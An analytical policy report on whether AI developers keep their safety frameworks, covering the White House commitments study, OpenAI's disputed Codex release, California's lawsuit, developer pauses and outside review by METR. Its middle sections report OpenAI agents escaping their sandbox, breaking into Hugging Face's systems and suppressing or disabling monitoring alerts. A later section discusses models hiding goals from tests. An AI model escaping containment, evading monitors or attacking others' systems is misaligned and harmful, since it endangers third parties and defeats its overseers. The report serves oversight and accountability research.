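Outsiders cannot yet say how often AI developers follow their frameworks, because most of the relevant conduct is private. The most systematic study covered earlier promises that 16 companies made to the White House, and found public evidence that the average company had done about half of what it promised. In 2026 a watchdog group and then the state of California accused OpenAI of breaking its own policies. OpenAI disputes both accusations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed or restricted powerful models. Those decisions are better evidence of real practice than a published policy, but it is often unclear whether the framework caused them.

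### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, protecting model weights, and reporting what the models could and could not do. They were much shorter than a safety framework but covered some of the same subjects.

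Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions, about cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company earned a point for a question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

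The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum's record looks better than that of Responsible Care, whose members cut pollution no faster than other chemical firms. But Wang and colleagues had only what the companies chose to publish about themselves, while King and Lenox had pollution figures.

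The companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%, partly because companies without models that generate pictures or sound got full marks. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

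Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual company scores it reports.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some points were generous. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore the share of promised actions for which a company had published adequate evidence, and the true rate of compliance could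 be higher or lower.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that had always tested its models before release would earn the same point as one that started because of its promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making each commitment, what they did about it and what they would not have done otherwise. They also found many of the promises, such as one to "empower" safety teams, too vague to score with confidence.

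### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Vague wording became a legal problem soon after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI thinks a model could help someone do significant harm through cyberattacks, especially if they automated it or used it at scale.

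Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had ignored this requirement, because it did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53 as well as its own framework.

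OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability and therefore didn't require the safeguards.

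The dispute was therefore first about what the framework meant, and then about what the model could do. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out this ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

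Other critics rejected OpenAI's reading of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, said it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the possible breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

The critics' strongest argument is about timing. If OpenAI knew the wording was unclear, it could have fixed the framework before it had a model whose release depended on how the wording was read. Publishing the narrower reading alongside the model made it look as if the company had adjusted the rule to fit the launch. But the framework was not just for show. OpenAI tested the model, sent it to an internal review group and publicly gave it a rating that was bound to attract criticism, when a company interested only in appearances might have found a reason to rate it lower.

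The state's response is unknown. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI mainly concerns later events.

A case over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been hard to win. The state would have had to persuade a judge that its reading of OpenAI's document was better than OpenAI's own, and then argue its case without a reliable test for autonomy. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly.

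### The Hugging Face break-in and what SB 53 missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the incident, though many people would expect a law on frontier AI to cover this kind of event.

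Nobody reported any injuries from the break-in, so it did not meet SB 53's test for a reportable loss of control. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. That was serious for the customers but far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The remaining category that might have required a report covers models that deceive their own developer, and it applies even if no one is hurt. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. This is debatable, because the exemption is for tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. Even if the exemption did not apply, the state would have had to show that the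 models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, so the company had a reasonable argument that it owed no report.

Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have required OpenAI only to send the state a confidential report. OpenAI went further by telling the public within days of Hugging Face's announcement. It had little choice about some of this, since Hugging Face had already revealed the attack and was likely to keep looking for the culprit.

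Incidents without an outside victim are easier to hide. KQED noted that, at the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterwards. Other developers may have had no escapes, failed to notice one, or decided not to disclose it, and SB 53 does little to show which.

Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong. He said he had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign, and that there was more to do as the technology changed. The reporting rule seems to result from that compromise. It covers disasters reasonably well but leaves out most of the near misses that might help prevent one.

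### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

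The proposal defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not a model that attacked only its own developer's systems, or one that escaped and posted on a public website. OpenAI had disclosed an escape like this last one the day before it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in.

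OpenAI was asking for a duty that its competitors would have to accept too, so it was giving up less than it might seem. It could also have started monitoring its own models without a law, but The Next Web reports that it had not said whether it would do so if the amendments failed. Calvin was sceptical of the company's motives but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

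The legislature had only days left in its session, and it was unclear whether it could pass the change in time. California laws passed at the end of a session usually take effect the following January unless lawmakers treat them as urgent, so even a successful amendment would probably not have been in force by early December.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state did not need SB 53's reporting rule to investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company.

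The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges in its introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued its tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and, by the company's own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, gives more detail about the policy. It says the state alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for.

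If the state proves this, it will show a gap between policy and practice at one of the richest developers in the world, so a lack of money would be a poor excuse. The state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But good monitoring may also have been technically difficult. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) notes testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test.

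The complaint also says that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. A loss of control could range from a minor escape to a serious attack, so most of the incidents may have been less serious than the one at Hugging Face, and not every incident necessarily broke a law. Still, if the figures are right, someone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have missed most of the incidents, and the full number came out only through an investigation.

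The state says even this disclosure was incomplete, and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says the company answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Companies often dispute how much a subpoena entitles the government to see, so a judge may find some of OpenAI's refusals justified. But an enforcer that has trouble getting records from a developer with a subpoena would have even less success without one.

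OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, stronger safeguards, and a new system for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). His statement that OpenAI had shared information constructively with the Attorney General contradicts the claim of obstruction. His point about other laboratories is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI broke its own policies.

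OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them. Boone writes that OpenAI also reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state has not yet proved that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, misled the public about them or obstructed the investigation.

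The complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, which gives AI developers an incentive to disclose less. They may reasonably worry that publishing an incident will give the state material for a lawsuit, much as Iowa's school administrators worried that reporting every suspected case of bullying would make their district look worse than others. The state could weaken this incentive by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency, as federal prosecutors do with companies that report their own misconduct.

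### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. According to the breakdown of the claims in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), the state argues that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, that it acted unfairly by developing powerful models without matching safeguards, and that its agents gained access to other people's systems by deception. The state also argues that the danger to everyone with a computer connected to the internet is a public nuisance. The breakdown does not mention SB 53, so the state has apparently not accused OpenAI of violating it.

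This is surprising if the state believes OpenAI ignored a requirement in its published framework, since that would violate SB 53. The state could also have used SB 53 in a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices and so lets prosecutors base a claim on the breach of another statute.

The older laws offer the state more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for civil penalties. Under them, the lawsuit asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money and give up profits from the alleged violations. The older laws' civil penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. A court might count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements.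 But an order to improve monitoring or give up profits could matter far more to OpenAI than either sum.

The framework may also have been too vague to support a claim under SB 53. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the state's lawyers could expect OpenAI to argue about what each sentence required and which models it covered. Under the older laws, they can argue that the company's conduct was unreasonable or its statements misleading without proving that it broke a particular promise. They may still add an SB 53 claim later.

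The complaint names eight state lawyers besides Bonta. The Department of Justice received only eight staff in total for SB 53, and not all of them are lawyers. Most of the lawyers on the complaint probably have other cases too, but one lawsuit against a determined developer could keep a team of that size busy for years. California's enforcement budget might therefore cover the response to one scandal but not checks on whether five developers are following their frameworks.

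Vinyas notes that other states suing OpenAI have asked for more specific orders than California has. Some want compulsory disclosure of incidents, and others want OpenAI to stop developing or evaluating new models until outsiders have verified its safeguards. California has asked for an order to end the alleged violations and fix their causes. If California wins, the judge may have to decide what adequate monitoring involves, which SB 53 left to the developers.

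### When developers slowed down

A delayed model is evidence of a working framework only if the framework caused the delay. A company may also slow down because of an accident, a lawsuit, a shortage of computing power or a wish to look responsible.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model repeatedly attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the pause while smaller ones continued, and that the company did not pause its research or customer products. OpenAI therefore gave up some progress on new models, but much less than the word "pause" might suggest.

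The accident at Hugging Face is the most likely cause of the pause. OpenAI's framework had been in force throughout the tests that led to the accident, but the pause came only afterwards. OpenAI also began to rewrite its safety rules after the breakouts. These repairs are valuable, but they suggest that OpenAI changed its framework in response to the accident more than it had changed its conduct to follow the framework.

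The framework may have mattered more for Astra, another OpenAI model. The Next Web reports that earlier in August, OpenAI had slowed Astra over "critical cyber risk". "Critical" is the level at which OpenAI's framework can require the company to halt development, so the decision may have followed from a threshold set in advance. But it also came within weeks of the break-in, when executives had reason to be careful about hacking. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework or the break-in mattered more unless OpenAI publishes the test results and its reasoning.

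Headwaters Wire mentions another pause, which is in the complaint. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October. The state's investigation was already public by then, and the subpoena arrived during the pause, so legal pressure could explain it, but so could a new safety problem. The pause lasted less than a week, so it might have done the company little harm.

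Sceptics suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. According to The Next Web, the journalist Pranav Dixit pointed out that the company could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee he interviewed took the breakouts more seriously, as a warning to secure training environments. But the employee thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. If the employee is right, a company's voluntary pause partly reflects a comfortable lead, and the company might not pause again if a rival were close behind.

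In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Restricting the release meant giving up sales to most customers, at least for a time. Anthropic's voluntary policy does not easily explain the decision, because it had no threshold for cyberattacks. The company's compliance framework may have contributed, and so may fear of being blamed if criminals used the model.

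Anthropic's policy had a clearer role in November, when the company stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic could have waited for clearer proof if it had wanted to avoid the threshold, especially since it estimates the normal rate of progress itself. The statement is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic took this part of its framework seriously.

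Anthropic also faced other pressures to disclose, however. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a share offering, so a company has a strong reason to disclose anything that might later look like a known risk. The outside evaluator METR had also published its own estimate of Anthropic's acceleration five days earlier. Stating that a model has met a threshold is only the first step set out in Anthropic's policy, and much of what follows happens where outsiders cannot see it.

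On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer intends, and that no incident had prompted it. The announcement came less than three weeks after the statement about the threshold, so the two may well be connected. But Anthropic's framework commits it to delaying a model only in limited circumstances, and Amodei presented this delay as a choice to pace development. If it was, Anthropic did more than its framework required.

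## Who reviews AI developers from outside today, and what would full review cost?

A few small organisations review the largest AI developers from outside, mostly by invitation. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, is the most active. It takes no money from the developers, but each developer controls what METR can see and how much of the evidence it can publish. A full review of the industry would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The developers could easily afford this, but there are not yet enough qualified people to do the work.

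### The reviews that exist

Until 2026, outside reviewers mostly tested models before release through an online interface. Such tests can show that a model is good at hacking, but not whether the developer would notice if the model hacked the developer's own computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which reviewers get roughly an employee's access and usually work in the developer's offices. The table lists the main reviews of this kind in 2026.

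| Subject | Staff and time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents | One METR employee, three weeks | Several previously unknown weaknesses |
| The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | METR and Redwood Research, six days on site | An account of what the agents did |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | One METR and one Redwood Research employee, three weeks | Several new weaknesses |
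| The speed of AI progress at Anthropic | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people, eleven weeks | Progress about twice as fast as before |

These reviews were small for the size of the companies. Charnock and colleagues note that the reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in could not question the model involved or look directly at OpenAI's infrastructure data. The reviewers also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

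But even a short review can find important gaps. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The break-in might have led OpenAI to do this even without METR's review.

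In an earlier project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control.

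METR receives money from foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers but accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units by which developers charge for the use of their models. If a developer withdrew its free tokens, METR's work would become more expensive.

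Anthropic went further in October 2026 by giving a METR team ongoing access like an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive has promised independent evaluators similar access.

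### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its longest published assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that improves AI could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them, and because Anthropic's voluntary policy sets a threshold at twice the normal rate of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews between August and October and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR received free tokens but was not paid for the work.

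METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The scores make some acceleration likely but do not establish that Anthropic's acceleration had passed a factor of two.

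METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings relied on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

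Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets METR as implying that the hidden case was stronger than the published one. That may be right, although METR warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

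### The August risk report

METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two, while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

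Using the private figures, METR put the speed-up at 1.97 times on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally accurate, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below its threshold, when the company itself was unsure.

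In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, a statement the review may have influenced.

METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report, from February. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had published a report on time would have found nothing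 wrong.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to hold Anthropic to account. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest.

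METR has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence against the first part of this charge. But friends may disagree openly about survey methods and still be slow to suspect each other of something worse. The point about authority is harder to answer. METR cannot make Anthropic act on its findings, and Anthropic can revoke whatever powers it grants, as Gyges notes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner.

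### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A reviewer also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

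The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs some control over confidential material, and agreeing to an outside review does not let every employee send the reviewer anything. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now be careful about what they tell METR. Those who are not careful have little legal protection, because SB 53's whistleblower rules do not cover reports to an outside reviewer such as METR. A written agreement listing what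 staff can tell a reviewer would protect both sides better than leaving each employee to guess.

### Proposals for fuller review

The most direct proposal is to have a third party check whether a developer does what its safety framework promises. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues think such reviews could make companies more likely to comply and give outsiders some assurance, but could also be expensive, leak secrets and damage a company's reputation. They set out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer assesses compliance, when reviews happen, how much becomes public, and how the findings affect the company's decisions. A company could start with the minimal options.

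Checking whether a company keeps its promises might not reveal that a promise is too weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that auditors judge a company against regulations, the industry's best practice and its own policies. The audit would cover misuse and unintended behaviour of the company's models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would look at the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses AI internally.

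Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. This was the best existing practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and considers risk across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
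- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted.
- An auditor at level 4 could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible because neither the technology nor the organisations exist. METR's November assessment arguably had the access that level 2 calls for, but it covered one subject rather than the whole company. Some of the people who wrote the proposal work at METR, the evaluator Apollo Research or the AI Underwriting Company, so it would expand the market for their work. That is a reason to examine claims that more auditing is urgent, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

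An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes a model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping reviewers in the company continuously. They recommend that reviewers first assess whether the developer notices harmful behaviour by its internal agents, whether its controls can stop those agents, and whether its models have concerning tendencies such as deception.

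Under their plan, reviewers would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to explain any refusal to grant it. The reviewers would publish a detailed report at least every three months. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. As the system matured, the worst problems would go to a government body.

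The developer could redact sensitive information, but only within narrow limits and never just because a finding was unfavourable. Anthropic's agreement with METR was looser, since it allowed redaction of any non-public information. Both would give the reviewer the right to tell readers when redactions matter.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is partly premature to talk of auditing and verification. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks reviewers should act more like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the reviewers too, which would make it harder for a company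 to get away with hiring a friendly one. Six weeks later, the redactions showed how difficult publishing evidence can be.

### What tests of behaviour cannot show

A reviewer who watches a model in thousands of situations may still not learn whether it has a hidden goal. A model that hides its goal whenever a situation looks like a test would give the same answers as a model with no hidden goal, and more tests of the same kind would not tell them apart.

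Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, object to treating good behaviour in tests as proof that a model has no hidden objectives or will not deceive people. They say that verifying such claims requires more access than reviewers have. They call this difference the "audit gap" and give SB 53 their worst rating for it. They accept that behavioural tests work well for many other purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a certain ability.

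The rating seems too harsh on SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe and follow its approach to risk, not to prove that its models have no hidden goals, and a reviewer can check whether a promised test took place without knowing whether the model has such goals. The objection is much stronger against a developer that cites clean test results as proof that a model is safe.

Seth and Sankarapu suggest giving reviewers access to the model's internal workings. One technique is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that detects patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only 5 answers in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe would flag those 5 along with about 10 honest ones. A probe trained on known examples of deception might also miss a new kind. Seth and Sankarapu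 say that these methods are not mature enough to close the gap.

### What full review would cost

Nobody seems to have published a price for a full review of a frontier developer. METR does not charge for its work, but its staffing gives a rough idea of the cost. Its assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of 2.5 people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. At an assumed $500,000 a year per reviewer, including salary, secure equipment and overheads, that comes to about $260,000, excluding the free tokens and Anthropic's staff time.

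Continuous review would cost more. On the same assumption, a team of six at one developer would cost $3 million a year, and a team that size at each of five developers would cost $15 million. A thorough review might need larger teams, with specialists in biology and computer security. Someone would also have to check the reviewers and act on their findings.

A proposed ballot initiative in California would create something closer to a full regulator, a seven-member commission that would review developers' safety plans, certify independent evaluators, carry out audits and sometimes delay the development of more capable systems. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expects this to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mainly from fees, annual assessments and penalties. Even $20 million would be about seven times what California budgeted for SB 53. The estimate is uncertain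 because nobody knows how many companies the commission would regulate or how actively it would use its powers.

These figures overlap, since the commission would do some auditing itself, but a total of $50 million a year for outside reviewers and a regulator seems reasonable. Split equally among five developers, that would be $10 million each, or 2% of revenue for a company that barely met SB 53's $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one that earned $20 billion. A charge based on revenue would be fairer to the smaller company.

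### Who should pay

Reviewers need independence from the developer, funding that lasts through bad years, and access to the company. Each funding source provides some of these better than others.

| Who pays | Independence | Stability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, by contract | Weak if it can choose and replace the reviewer | Lasts while the law or the developer wants it | Can be deep, on terms the developer negotiates |
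| All developers, by a levy | Strong if a public body sets the levy and assigns reviewers | Good, unless revenue falls or companies leave | Needs a legal right of entry |
| The public budget | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Exposed to deficits and elections | Needs a legal right of entry |
| Insurers | Fairly good, since the insurer pays for some disasters | Depends on whether developers must buy cover | The insurer can refuse cover without it |
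| Donors | Good if they have no stake in the developers | Depends on donors' priorities | Only what the developer grants |

Under most current proposals for audits, the developer would pay, as under Illinois's law. This is simple and costs taxpayers nothing, but Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently. They would also make auditors disclose their financial ties and would stop companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency.

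The Californian initiative, for example, would charge each company a levy of up to 0.5% of its revenue from California or, in some cases, of its spending on AI research there. A company with $2 billion in Californian revenue would therefore pay up to $10 million if the levy were based on revenue. The state could lend the commission up to $10 million to start, and the commission would have to repay the loan with interest.

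Anthropic's June 2026 framework for regulation, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), similarly suggests government funding or a common pool of money so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer.

Insurers have a financial reason to judge AI risks carefully, but only up to the most a policy can pay out. If that limit is $1 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it would have little reason to pay for work that prevents only the larger. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit cover from developers that sell to governments. That might pay for checks on ordinary cyberattacks and data theft, but probably not on the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly about.

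Charity can pay for more than one might expect. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, although this money also has to cover its research and other projects. Donations have let METR develop its methods before any law required them. But they are a poor permanent arrangement, because the donors could stop giving and METR still has no right to enter a developer's offices.

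A levy seems the best way to fund routine reviews, as long as someone other than the developer assigns the reviewer, as in the Gujarat experiment. The government would still need its own budget to enforce the law, and a few donors could usefully fund reviewers to ask questions that neither the government nor the developers want to raise.

### Too few qualified auditors

Funding alone would not immediately produce enough reviewers. The website of METR, the best-known organisation in the field, lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership. Teams of six at five developers would need 30 people, so METR could not fill them even if it stopped all its other work. The people best able to do the work often work at the developers or have friends who do. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, which would protect independence but make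 hiring even harder.

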